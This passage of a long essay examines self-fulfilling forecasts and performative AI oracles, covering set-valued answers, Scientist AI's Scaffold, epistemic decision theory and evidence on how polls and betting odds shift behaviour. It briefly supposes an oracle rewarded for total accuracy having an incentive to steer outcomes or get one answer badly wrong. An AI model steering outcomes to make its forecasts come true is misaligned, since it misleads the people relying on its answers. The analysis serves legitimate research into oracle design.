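The investor in the earlier example gets back three times her stake if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. Based on the range, her expected return could be anything from €0.30 to €2.70 for each euro, while the real figure is about €1.23. Singh and colleagues describe this difficulty in general terms. A single probability always lets her rank her options by expected payoff, but with a set, one option clearly beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Here neither investing nor staying out does. Because the oracle has left the choice of probability to her,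 she needs a further rule. If she averages over the range, she invests, and if she prepares for the worst, she stays out.

The narrower answer, [0.1, 0.4], doesn't settle the matter either. If the oracle announces it, the chance of success is 0.22, so she should expect only about €0.67, but the announced interval gives her a range from €0.30 to €1.20.

The oracle could publish 0.41 alongside the range, but that would be a different announcement. If everyone ignored the range and acted on 0.41, the chance would fall to 0.32. Heitzig's definition allows for this, since it only requires that acting on a number in [0.1, 0.9] leads to another number in that range. But the range is so wide that the investor can now expect to lose money even though the chance stays inside it. An extra number that everyone acted on would be accurate only if it were self-consistent, so the oracle would again have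 to choose between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The investor could calculate 0.41 herself and keep it private, as long as her own money was too little to affect the outcome.

Readers may also misunderstand what the range means. Singh and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70% because she has limited data and an imperfect model. The founder's oracle may know her reaction function perfectly and still report [0.1, 0.9], because the outcome depends on how people respond. An investor could easily mistake the width for ignorance and wait until the oracle knows more, but better data about the company would not narrow the range. If the oracle is uncertain about g as well, a single interval would have to express both kinds of uncertainty, and readers could not separate them.

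### Training an oracle that reports sets

A set of probabilities is difficult to score against what happens. If 41 out of 100 startups succeed after hearing [0.1, 0.9], the range was correct, but it would also have been correct if 15 or 85 had succeeded. Several earlier results show that no scoring rule can make honest reporting of a set always the uniquely best policy. Singh and colleagues recover these results when the forecaster doesn't know how the decision-maker will use the set. They avoid the problem by having the decision-maker announce several possible ways of using the set, such as averaging or preparing for the worst, with a probability for each. A scoring rule randomised over these can then make honesty the uniquely best policy.

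Heitzig avoids the difficulty by never scoring the set. A neural network predicts the single probability that would follow each possible announcement, and separate software searches for the least answer. If the oracle announces [0.1, 0.9] and the network's unannounced estimate for that announcement is 0.41, developers score the 0.41 against the outcome with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Training then doesn't reward the network for steering the search, provided that no training signal passes back through the choice of set.

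But developers can score only the estimate for the set that the oracle announced, while the search also relies on estimates for all the others. There are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, 5,151 intervals with whole percentages at their ends, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets of whole percentages. Heitzig lists how to estimate the unobserved reactions as an open question. The interval theorem reduces the problem because, under its two conditions, only the reactions to single numbers matter. However, an oracle that always announced intervals might never observe those reactions.

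### What people still have to decide

The rule depends on the baseline for more than the jump at 0.8. If the empty set did not count as a part of every answer, {0.1}, {0.8} and {0.9} would each be strongly self-consistent again, and the smallest set to satisfy the definition would be the empty one. Only the baseline singles out one useful answer. This is in tension with Heitzig's objection to counterfactual questions, that someone who reads the answer is not in the world where nobody does. The upper end of [0.1, 0.4] comes from that world. If people act on any part of the interval, the startup's chance is at most 0.31.

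The baseline can also make an answer useless. Take the election with the strong underdog effect, where the baseline is 55% and only a forecast of 52% is self-consistent. Suppose the voters' rule applies to every figure a pollster might publish, within the limits of 0 and 100%. A strongly self-consistent interval must contain 55% and every figure that repeated correction produces from there. Those figures swing more and more widely, so the interval has to cover everything from 0 to 100%. Heitzig proves that the least answer is [0, 1] only if no narrower set is strongly self-consistent, and concludes that the oracle gives an empty answer only when the outcome is that open. But in this election, a pollster who published 52% would have been exactly right. The interval theorem doesn't apply because g is decreasing.

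Someone also has to choose between the least answer and the even-handed one. Neither gives the oracle any discretion, but the founder's chance of success is 0.22 after the first and 0.41 after the second. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. The even-handed answer is much more sensitive to errors in the curve. If g were half a percentage point lower throughout, the least interval would hardly change, but 0.8 and 0.9 would no longer be self-consistent, and the even-handed interval would shrink from [0.10, 0.90] to about [0.09, 0.40].

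How people react to ranges can matter as much as either choice. If everyone acts on the lowest number in [0.1, 0.9], the startup's chance is 0.1, and if everyone acts on the highest, it is 0.9. The answer is correct in both cases. Suppose instead that investors refuse to invest when the reported range is wider than ten percentage points, and that the company then has a 5% chance. The least interval becomes [0.05, 0.40], which is also too wide, so announcing it leaves the founder with a 5% chance. Announcing any of the three single numbers, even the lowest, would have given her a better one.

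Heitzig offers the least answer as a rule for Scientist AI's Scaffold because an auditor could check it without judging which outcomes are desirable. But in the design by Bengio and colleagues, the Scaffold answers each question with one number or none, a mismatch Heitzig acknowledges. The designers would have to let the Scaffold release sets, because reducing a set to one number would require another rule for choosing that number.

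## Whether the asker should want a self-consistent answer

Heitzig's sets, the Scaffold's rule and the procedures that hold the outcome fixed are all meant to give an answer that stays true after people read it. The counterfactual reading does not require this. Whether the founder should mind depends on what she and her readers want the answer for.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that people need self-consistency to rely on a prediction. If nothing limits the gap between the announced probability and the resulting one, the real chance could be far from the published number, and nobody can draw a useful conclusion from it. Suppose a supplier whose order is too small to affect the company's fate has to decide whether to deliver parts to the founder on credit. She should probably refuse if the oracle announces 0.1 and deliver if it announces 0.9. Both decisions are right because the announced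 number is the company's actual chance.

But she would be right to rely on 0.1 even if publishing it ruined the company. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that people might care about more than self-consistency. Ideally, they would want a very capable oracle not to think about its influence at all. Failing that, they would want it to choose good self-consistent answers over bad ones.

### True predictions that do harm

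Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, go further and reject self-consistency as an aim for predictions that help decide who gets something, such as a hospital bed or a training place. One of their examples is based on a study in Pittsburgh, where a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had a history of asthma, because doctors had always sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. If doctors began to admit only patients with a high predicted risk, they would send asthmatics home, and more asthmatics would die.

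Making the prediction self-consistent would cause the same problem as with the cardiovascular risk score. The forecaster would have to announce a middling risk, and asthmatics would get less treatment than they need.

Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk especially insidious, because the records confirm them. In one of their examples, an employment service predicts who will be out of work for a long time. Some caseworkers deny training places to high-risk people because they think training would be wasted on them, and those people then stay unemployed, as predicted. But in Swiss data that Zezulka and Genin had analysed earlier, training tended to help high-risk workers more than others.

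They trace the trouble to an ambiguity. "This patient is at high risk" can mean that she is at high risk unless the doctor acts, or that she is at high risk whatever the doctor does. An ordinary forecast means neither. It estimates what will happen if the doctor proceeds as usual, so it includes a guess about the very decision she is trying to make. In symbols, it estimates

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

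where Y¹ is the outcome if she intervenes, Y⁰ is the outcome if she doesn't, and D is 1 or 0 depending on which she does. Zezulka and Genin would report Y¹ and Y⁰ separately. People with different goals could then use the same predictions. A caseworker who wants to help the neediest and a colleague who wants to get the most people back to work could both see how much difference training would make to a particular person.

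### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have studied a one-person version of the problem, in which the outcome depends on what someone believes rather than on what an oracle announces. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) discuss two cases that Hilary Greaves published in 2013. In Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers unconfident staff, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her confidence that she will get it.

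| | Leap | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if confidence is x | x | 1 − x |
| Self-consistent confidence | every value | 0.5 only |
| Expected squared error | x(1 − x) | (1 − x)³ + x³ |
| Confidence with the smallest error | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a belief as a choice whose only payoff is accuracy. The evidential version evaluates a belief by how accurate it would probably be given that you hold it, and the causal version by how accurate it would be if you adopted it. The two versions agree about both of Greaves's cases, because confidence in those cases both causes the outcome and is evidence of it. Both imply that the jumper should be certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, and that Alice should have a confidence of 0.5.

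The two versions differ when a belief indicates the outcome but doesn't affect it. Suppose that a reliable predictor foresaw the jumper's confidence last week and set the width of the chasm to match. On the evidential version, he should still have a confidence of 0 or 1. On the causal version, changing his mind now would not change the width. If his confidence is 0.7, he thinks his chance is 0.7, and any other confidence would have a larger expected error. The same is true of every other value, so he has no reason to change his confidence, whatever it is.

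Konek and Levinstein think it is a mistake to rate the act of adopting a belief, as both versions do. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes butter when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like her record, so they should fit the world, and nobody should get credit for changing the world to fit them. Similarly, a husband could ensure that his wife wants her birthday present by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks, but this isn't how to choose a good present.

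On their view, a belief is irrational if the person holding it should expect another belief to fit the world as it now is better. In Leap, every confidence is rational. In Promotion, someone with confidence 0.3 knows that her chance is 0.7, so 0.3 is irrational, and only 0.5 is rational. The rational beliefs are therefore exactly the self-consistent ones. For the founder they would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, while rating the act would favour 0 or 1, as the quadratic score did.

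Greaves's hardest case shows what can go wrong when an agent pursues accuracy by any means. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten others are indoors. The ten can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain of the child she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is at best 2.5. If she convinces herself that nobody is there, she is wrong about that child but can predict the other ten with certainty, and her total error is 1. An oracle rewarded for its total accuracy on these eleven questions would have the same incentive to get one of them badly wrong.

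Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, doubts that Konek and Levinstein can ignore a belief's effects while saying that rational beliefs are a means to accuracy. By analogy, a car is valuable because of its market price, however it got that price, but a trader choosing between two cars should still consider how buying each would change its price.

Marxen doesn't recommend aiming for accuracy either. In Marxen's example, a student called Sony will do badly in a course if he becomes too pessimistic to prepare for it, and judging from experience, he has a 50% chance of avoiding this. If he believes he has a 50% chance of doing badly, his expected squared error is 0.25. If he were certain of doing badly, he would almost surely be right, so the error would be close to zero. Marxen still thinks 50% is clearly the rational belief. It is a good forecast while Sony doesn't know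 what mood he will be in. But if he knew he had settled on 50%, he would know he wasn't too pessimistic to prepare, and 50% would be too high.

### The leap in the Alps

In *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, the American philosopher William James argued that people may sometimes believe more than their evidence supports. His example, reproduced in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, is a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a terrible jump. The climber has never made a jump like it, so he has no evidence that he can. Hope and confidence would steady his feet. But if he has just read *The Ethics of Belief*, W. K. Clifford's essay against believing things on insufficient evidence, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and then jump in despair.

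The usual reply is that survival gives the climber a reason to make himself confident, but is not evidence that he will succeed. Konek and Levinstein illustrate this distinction with someone whose evidence suggests that a partner is unfaithful, but who may be better off believing otherwise. The reply has little force in Greaves's version of the leap. If the jumper becomes 0.9 confident that he will succeed, his chance of success becomes 0.9, and his evidence then supports his belief. He can therefore choose the most useful belief without going against his evidence.

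Few real leaps succeed just because the climber is confident. Suppose his chance of success is 0.3 + 0.4x, where x is his confidence that he will succeed. The only self-consistent confidence is 0.5. If he is certain of success, his chance rises to 0.7 and he is overconfident by 30 percentage points. James's climber might think this worthwhile, because he has no other way off the ledge. But if he could instead wait for a rescue party, with a 0.8 chance of survival, false certainty would lead him to jump when he should have waited.

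The founder has some of both problems. If she and her investors believe her chance of success is 0.9, they are more hopeful than if they believed it was 0.1, and no less accurate. If they believed it was 1, the actual chance would rise to 0.95, but they would overestimate it by five points. That might be acceptable if she only wants encouragement to keep working, but she should not use the overestimate to decide whether to mortgage her house.

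### Deciding by predicting

The philosopher David Velleman holds that this kind of freedom to believe is part of everyday decision-making. In *Free Will XV*, Holton summarises Velleman's paper "Epistemic Freedom" as treating an intention as a self-fulfilling belief, in which you believe that you will do something as a result of having that very belief. Before the founder decides, she could say "I will move to Berlin" or "I will stay in Lyon", and whichever she affirmed would be correct. Velleman thinks this helps explain why the future seems open to us. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that such accounts could explain why people seem free while deliberating even if they aren't, but considers explanations based on our ignorance more promising.

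Reaber works out the same idea for probabilities in *Rational Feedback*. Suppose the founder knows that everybody can tell how confident she is, and that her company's chance of success will be a function g of that confidence.

1. Her confidence is c, and she knows this.
2. She therefore knows that the company's chance is g(c).
3. A rational person who knows the chance of an event is exactly that confident of it.
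4. Her confidence must therefore be g(c), so c = g(c).

A rational founder must end up at a self-consistent value, but the argument gives no reason to prefer any one of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 over the others. Reaber suspects that rationality has no informative rule for choosing between them. Choosing the most accurate belief would mean picking the value farthest from one half, here either 0.1 or 0.9, but Reaber finds it implausible that rationality requires extreme beliefs.

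Velleman's critics reply that a rational belief has to be a response to evidence, and before the founder settles on 0.9, she has no evidence for 0.9 rather than 0.1. Velleman thinks this requirement is a prejudice that comes from thinking about beliefs that don't affect their own truth. Reaber leans towards Velleman, because the requirement wouldn't make anyone's beliefs truer, more reliable or better calibrated, and it is hard to see what else it would achieve.

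In another of Reaber's examples, the king of Mars makes you his adviser. Every morning you study a prisoner's case, the king finds out how confident you are that the prisoner will be executed, and he executes the prisoner with that probability. At first you might think you were forecasting, but after many days you might come to feel that you were deciding who lives. An oracle is in much the same position when each of several answers would come true if the oracle gave it. If someone has to choose among those answers, the founder has a better claim to do so than the oracle, since it is her company.

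### Whether the founder can predict her own effort

The reaction function predicts the founder's own effort, among other things, but she may be unable to predict it herself while she is deciding how hard to work. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that people cannot assign probabilities to their options while they are choosing between them. One argument for this is that if a friend offers the founder an even-odds bet that she will work this weekend, her acceptance doesn't show how likely she thought it was, because she can take the bet and then work to win it.

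The decision theorist James Joyce disagreed with Levi. Liu and Price think the dispute is mainly about words, because Joyce uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently. They also think Joyce accepts the most plausible version of the thesis. The encyclopedia entry *Self Prediction* discusses a related argument that it is logically impossible to know now what you will decide only later.

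Even so, people have to plan around their own weaknesses. White (2020) argues in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* that predictions of our own free choices can bear on what we ought to do, because imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves. White defends this against the objection that it lets people evade responsibility for what they do. If the founder knows bad news usually makes her give up after a month, she can arrange weekly meetings with someone who will keep her going. But if she skips tonight's work because she predicts she probably will, she is using the prediction as an excuse.

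To decide tonight whether to work hard, the founder needs her company's chance of success under each choice, and she can't get these from a self-consistent answer alone. Suppose the oracle has announced 0.1. The company's chance is then 0.25 if she works hard and 0.05 if she doesn't, and a quarter of founders in her position work hard, so the average is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1. The supplier can use this average as it stands, but for the founder it includes a guess about what she is still deciding. The oracle's answer is still correct if she works hard, even though her chance is then 0.25.

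An oracle that is never wrong would not solve this. Suppose it announces that her company will survive, which is true only because she will accept a dull contract. The prediction is correct given the choice she makes, but it doesn't guarantee that the company would survive if she chose differently. If she assumes that the company will survive whatever she does, she will see no need for the contract and may turn it down. (Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, there is no point in calling a doctor.) If she assumes that the prediction holds for only some of her options, she needs to know which ones before she can use it to compare them.

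If she did know which choice the prediction relied on, she could choose otherwise and prove it wrong. Bob defied the machine this way. Fred does the same in Broadview Press' *15.7 Free Will* (2011) when he reads in a book which socks he will wear and then puts on a different pair. A reliable oracle would therefore have to avoid announcements that such a founder would try to disprove.

### One number, the baseline or the whole curve

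Before anyone publishes a forecast, the oracle can help the founder most by giving her the whole curve g and the baseline. She would then see that publishing 0.9 would give her company a 90% chance without misleading anybody. If the oracle told her only 0.1, she might never learn that this was possible. The curve shows what would follow from each possible announcement and leaves the choice to her, as Zezulka and Genin want predictions to do for treatments.

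Zezulka and Genin's recommendation assumes that reporting Y¹ and Y⁰ affects which option people choose but not how well each option works, which may not hold for the founder. In the hospital, doctors who read that a patient will do well in intensive care might become complacent, or a patient who overheard a bad prediction might respond less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small if the people who choose a treatment don't also give it, and if predictions are kept private or shared with patients sensitively. But the founder both chooses a plan and carries it out. After seeing the curve, she also knows that 0.1 would have come true just as easily as 0.9. If this shakes her confidence, publishing 0.9 may no longer lead to 0.9.

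The curve is much less useful when all the investors see it, because each has to guess which number the others will act on. As with the range from 0.1 to 0.9, an investor can't tell from it whether investing will pay, and her own decision can't bring about either outcome. A single self-consistent number would solve this problem, as long as she thought the others believed it.

The oracle could give the curve to the founder privately and let her publish one self-consistent number. The choice would then be made by someone with an interest in the outcome instead of by the oracle. Reaber similarly suggests that an influential blogger who supports a candidate but wants to be honest predict the highest vote share that would come true if predicted.

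Readers may also stop trusting numbers chosen for their effects. Perdomo has proposed using predictions to steer people towards good outcomes, and Zezulka and Genin object with an invented example in which caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people at moderate risk. To help more women get training, the forecasters start to label more of them as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the estimates have shifted, suspect that the real risks are higher, and give the places to people with low predicted risk, who are more often men. Investors might discount the founder's number in the same way, and the Scaffold's too if they knew its rule.

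### Which answer suits which asker

| Who is asking | What she has to decide | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier or small investor | Whether to deal with the company after the announcement | The self-consistent number that everyone else has read |
| An editor with an unpublished forecast | Whether to publish it | The baseline, and the chance after publication |
| The founder, before publication | What to announce | The whole curve and the baseline |
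| The founder, after publication | How hard to work | Her chance at each level of effort, given the announcement |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different rows of this table in mind. Oesterheld and colleagues want a number that readers can act on after an announcement, while Zezulka and Genin are thinking of people whose decisions will change the outcome. Both can have what they want if the oracle can answer each person privately and the answers don't leak, but the dispute is harder to avoid when everybody reads the same answer.

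Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment. They could randomly assign comparable startups to receive a self-consistent number, the baseline, or the curve, then record how many succeed and what their investors earn. If reactions were as strong as in the founder's example, 31% would succeed after reading the baseline of 0.4 and 10% after reading 0.1. With about 55 companies in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

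The experiment would not show how to weigh an accurate forecast against a better outcome. For this founder, the oracle can avoid the choice by announcing 0.9. But suppose another startup has a baseline of 0.4, and its only self-consistent answer is 0.1. If the oracle announces 0.1, the supplier gets an accurate forecast, but the announcement lowers the company's chance of success from 40% to 10%. If the oracle says nothing and nobody reacts to its silence, the company keeps its 40% chance, but the supplier has to decide without a forecast.

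## How strongly people react to predictions, and whether this can be known in advance

The founder's curve is made up, and part of it is steep. An oracle can have several self-consistent answers only if, over some range, the outcome moves at least as far as the announcement. In practice, the problem therefore arises only where people react strongly to predictions. To measure the curve's slope, researchers have to announce different numbers to comparable people. Comparing people who saw a forecast with people who saw none gives only the baseline and one point on the curve.

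### Polls about policies

A survey of 234 Americans in the winter of 2011–12 comes close to measuring a slope directly. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) asked each person how likely they were to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, participants read a figure for national support for each policy, which the experimenters had drawn at random from 20% to 80%, and then answered the original questions again. The slopes in the table are each rise divided by 60, the width of the range.

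| Policy | Rise in support when the published figure goes from 20% to 80% | Average slope | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade agreements | 13.5 points | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Fewer troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| All three together | 8.1 points | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

These average slopes are far below 1, though the slope may be steeper over part of the range. Even so, if publishing a higher figure never lowers support, two self-consistent figures can be no further apart than the total rise in support. A pollster asking about free trade could find that 45% and 55% would both come true if published, but not 30% and 70%.

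People without firm opinions reacted most. Rothschild and Malhotra estimated that someone who began at exactly 50% moved by about 19 points over the whole range, a slope of 0.31, while someone who began at 0 or 100% hardly moved. But the experiment recorded people's stated intentions minutes after they had read a single figure, so it can't show how they would vote after months of similar polls.

Another version of the work, *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, also told people the probability that a policy would pass, which had no detectable effect. The paper suggests that low public support put people off a policy, but high support didn't attract them. If so, the reaction curve would be nearly flat in its upper half.

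LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes an experiment, much like the founder asking again, in which later survey respondents learned how earlier ones had answered. Their opinions ended up similar to those of people who saw no poll, apart from some signs of a bandwagon effect on vaccination.

### Why a small effect on votes can be a large effect on the odds

Many election forecasts give a candidate's probability of winning instead of a vote share, and people can react very differently to the two. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?* (2020) that an expected vote share of 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, means an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

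With the same standard error, each extra point of vote share in a tied race adds about 20 points to the probability of winning. So if raising the announced probability by one point gained the candidate just 0.05 points of the vote, the reaction function for the probability of winning would have a slope of 1. If a bandwagon effect added eight points of vote share in total as the announced probability rose from 0 to 1, the probabilities 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97 would all be self-consistent.

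An effect of 0.05 points per point is hard to detect. Over Rothschild and Malhotra's range it would be three points, and the standard error of their combined estimate was 2.3 points. They would have needed about 1,050 people, instead of 234, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from a small survey therefore can't rule out several self-consistent probabilities in a close race.

The direction of the effect matters too. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. Players started with $15, could pay $1 to vote, and gained or lost $2 depending on whether their team won. Before deciding whether to vote, each player saw a randomly chosen probability that their team would win. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when this probability was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 percentage points when it was 40 points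 away.

This gives a slope of about 0.17 in size for turnout, but not a slope for the probability of winning, which depends on whose supporters stay at home. If equal numbers of both candidates' supporters do, the odds don't change. If mainly the favourite's supporters do, the forecast lowers the favourite's chance of winning and has only one self-consistent value. If mainly the underdog's supporters do, there could be several. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts in 2016 mostly discouraged supporters of the favourite, Hillary Clinton.

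The marketing researcher Oleg Urminsky objected that he and Lucy Shen had found no significant effect on voting intentions, even after pooling four studies with 854 people. Westwood's team replied that about 93% of people in such surveys say they will vote, which leaves little room for an effect to show. They added that voting in their game had a cost. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to be informative and didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election. In the comments on Gelman's post, one reader argued that a forecast should account for the effect of its own publication, and another replied that several forecasts would then be valid.

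Field experiments with real turnout records found a much smaller effect than the game did. For *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some voters in 13 US states the closest recent poll for their 2010 governor's race and others the least close one. The polls changed what voters believed about the race but not whether they voted. In 2014 the researchers sent similar information by postcard to about 80,000 households, and could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from the close poll. The experiments could still have missed an effect, because some people may never have read the postcard, and total turnout would stay the same if more of one candidate's supporters voted and equally fewer of the other's did.

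### Readers who move in opposite directions

Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, point out that bandwagon and underdog effects can cancel each other out in the totals. They followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election. Voters who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, and those who cared more about fairness were more likely to switch to a trailing one. Two simulated elections in which the researchers manipulated both factors supported these findings.

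The cancellation makes it harder for psychologists to learn why people switch, but it matters less for an oracle, because g depends only on the net effect. That effect depends on the audience, so a slope measured in one electorate may be wrong for another. Lammers and colleagues cite a study of Brazil's 2018 election, in which technical faults delayed some people's votes until after the first results were out, and these voters moved towards the leader. In India, where states stopped the publication of polls at different times, trailing parties did better when polls were available. Neither study varied the announced figure, so neither gives a slope.

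The reaction also depends on how a forecaster presents the number. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 2,934 respondents a real forecast of the 2022 French presidential election. Those who saw its projected vote shares lowered their expectation of Emmanuel Macron's vote by almost five points, while those who saw only its probability that he would reach the second round raised theirs by about as much. The experiment gives no slope either, but it shows that an oracle needs a separate g for each format.

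Readers also don't fully believe the number they are given. In another experiment, Westwood and colleagues told people that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning. When asked about that chance, people answered 70% on average. If readers always moved about half of the way from 50% to the announced figure, they would react about half as strongly to a change in that figure as to an equal change in their own belief.

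### Founders, patients and borrowers

The closest evidence for startups is economist Sabrina Howell's study of new-venture competitions, in some of which founders privately learned how the judges had ranked them. Low-ranked founders who learned their rank were more likely to abandon their ventures than low-ranked founders in other competitions who didn't. These founders reacted to bad news, but a rank is not a probability of success, and investors didn't react because the ranks were private. To measure the slope for the founder's question, someone would have to announce different probabilities of success for similar companies and show them to investors as well as founders.

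In medicine, a high risk score usually lowers the risk by prompting treatment, so the reaction curve falls and can have only one self-consistent score. Several self-consistent scores could exist if doctors withheld treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, since a worse score would then worsen the patient's prospects. The earlier result on harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, covers such cases, but it is a theorem about accurate models and doesn't measure how strongly doctors respond.

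Lending can also produce a rising curve. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites research on this effect and on teachers' expectations, which can improve pupils' performance. This research shows that predictions affect outcomes, but a question can have several self-consistent answers only if the effect is of a particular size.

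### Betting odds in the news

Published market odds now reach large audiences. Late in 2025, the prediction market Kalshi agreed to supply CNN and CNBC with live probabilities (Good Authority, *The perils of election prediction markets*, 2025). Fortune (2026) expected traders to bet billions of dollars on the US midterms of November 2026, and reported that election officials planned to tell voters that odds are not polls or vote counts. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* reports a fear that poor odds could discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, but gives no measurement of the effect.

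*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) defines the quantity that needs measuring, which is how much an outcome changes when the market's probability changes, but doesn't estimate it. The paper instead scores price movements by how persistent, one-sided and widely shared the trading behind them was. After the presidential debate in June 2024, Donald Trump's odds on the prediction market Polymarket rose 11 points, but four hours later they were only 2 points above where they started. After the assassination attempt in July, they rose 11 points again and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the second movement had much more social force. This is plausible, but voters and donors were also reacting to the shooting itself, so even data on their behaviour wouldn't isolate the effect of the odds.

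A forecasting error comes closer to isolating the effect of a prediction. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% and US government bond yields briefly rose by two to four basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). This suggests that traders follow forecasts, although some of them may have misread the same counts, and it doesn't show whether voters follow traders.

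Fabricated numbers are another source of announcements that contain no information. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes a 21-year-old who invented polls and said he wanted to see how fast they would spread. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) examines whether price changes caused by random trades last. Random trades shift a published probability for reasons unrelated to the event, so researchers could use them to measure g if they tracked the events' outcomes as well as the prices.

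Nechepurenko argues that donors, party officials and journalists respond to odds much more strongly than ordinary voters. The founder's investors resemble donors more than voters, since they want to know whether others will invest too. The small slopes from opinion surveys may therefore understate how strongly investors would react to her forecast.

### The announcements nobody made

Even an oracle with a long and accurate record may have little information about g. Suppose it has forecast thousands of startups, each time computing a score s from the order book and announcing p = s, and at every level of p the forecasts matched the observed frequency. Perhaps nobody reacted and each company's chance was s all along, or perhaps each company's chance was whatever the oracle announced. Any mixture of the two, wp + (1 − w)s for a weight w between 0 and 1, fits equally well. More records can't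 distinguish these explanations if p and s are equal in all of them. But for a company with s = 0.1, announcing 0.9 would change nothing under the first explanation and would raise its chance to 0.9 under the second.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They want to learn the reaction function for each kind of case, E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], which is the expected outcome Y for a case with features x if the forecaster announces ŷ. If a fixed formula turns features into forecasts, data on features, forecasts and outcomes don't determine this function.

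Ignoring the effect of predictions on outcomes leads to errors as soon as the forecasts change. If the outcome moves by half a point for each announced point, and a new model's forecasts are 20 points higher than the old model's, an estimate of the outcome based on the old records will be 10 points too low. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore urge organisations to store each prediction along with the outcome, because the size of the effect is hard to recover without both.

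They also identify three situations in which ordinary records are enough:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, for example because the forecaster adds noise to protect privacy. Similar cases then receive different numbers.
- The forecasting formula is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Irregularities in the outcomes that match irregularities in the forecasts are then a sign of the forecasts' influence.
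- The forecasts take only a few values. If the oracle rounds to the nearest tenth, startups scoring 0.449 and 0.451 are almost identical, but one hears 0.4 and the other 0.5.

On the founder's curve, the success rate would jump from 31% to 42% at that rounding boundary. With about 310 companies on each side, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the jump. The analyst would need about 50,000 on each side to show that the curve's slope was above 1.

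### What randomised announcements can supply

The most direct way to measure the reaction is to randomise the announcement and record what happens. But investors would ignore a number they knew was random, so the measured curve would be flat and wouldn't apply to genuine forecasts.

Small random changes to genuine forecasts are easier to defend, but they reveal only the part of the curve near the usual answer. Suppose the oracle normally tells companies like the founder's 0.1, and now randomly tells some 0.08 and others 0.12. With about 3,700 companies in each group, it would probably detect that they react, but it would have no evidence about what happens after an announcement of 0.9.

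Startups also compete for the same money. If half of them hear 0.9 and the other half 0.4, investors may move their funds from the second group to the first. The difference between the groups would then overstate the effect of telling every company 0.9. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that each case responds only to its own forecast, and leave such spillovers to later work. An experimenter could reduce the problem by randomising whole cities or industries, but this would leave far fewer independent comparisons.

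### Repeated cases and causal models

Hospitals, schools and lenders see many similar cases, so they can learn from repetition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of an early warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out. If the system works, it should flag the right pupils, and its warnings should make them less likely to drop out. A school that only checks whether the flagged pupils dropped out would mistake this success for a forecasting error.

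Repetition helps less if people learn from one another's reactions. British general elections from 1885 to 1910 lasted a fortnight or more, and voters in later constituencies knew the earlier results. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* finds that the swing to the eventual winner typically peaked about halfway through and then declined. In the paper's model, uninformed voters first take an early lead as a sign that better-informed people favour the party. They then infer from a large swing on the second day that many others were as uninformed as they were, so they give the lead less weight. The data can't be used to estimate the slope of g, because these voters were responding to results rather than forecasts. But an oracle's audience might learn in the same way, and its reaction to the tenth forecast could differ from its reaction to the first.

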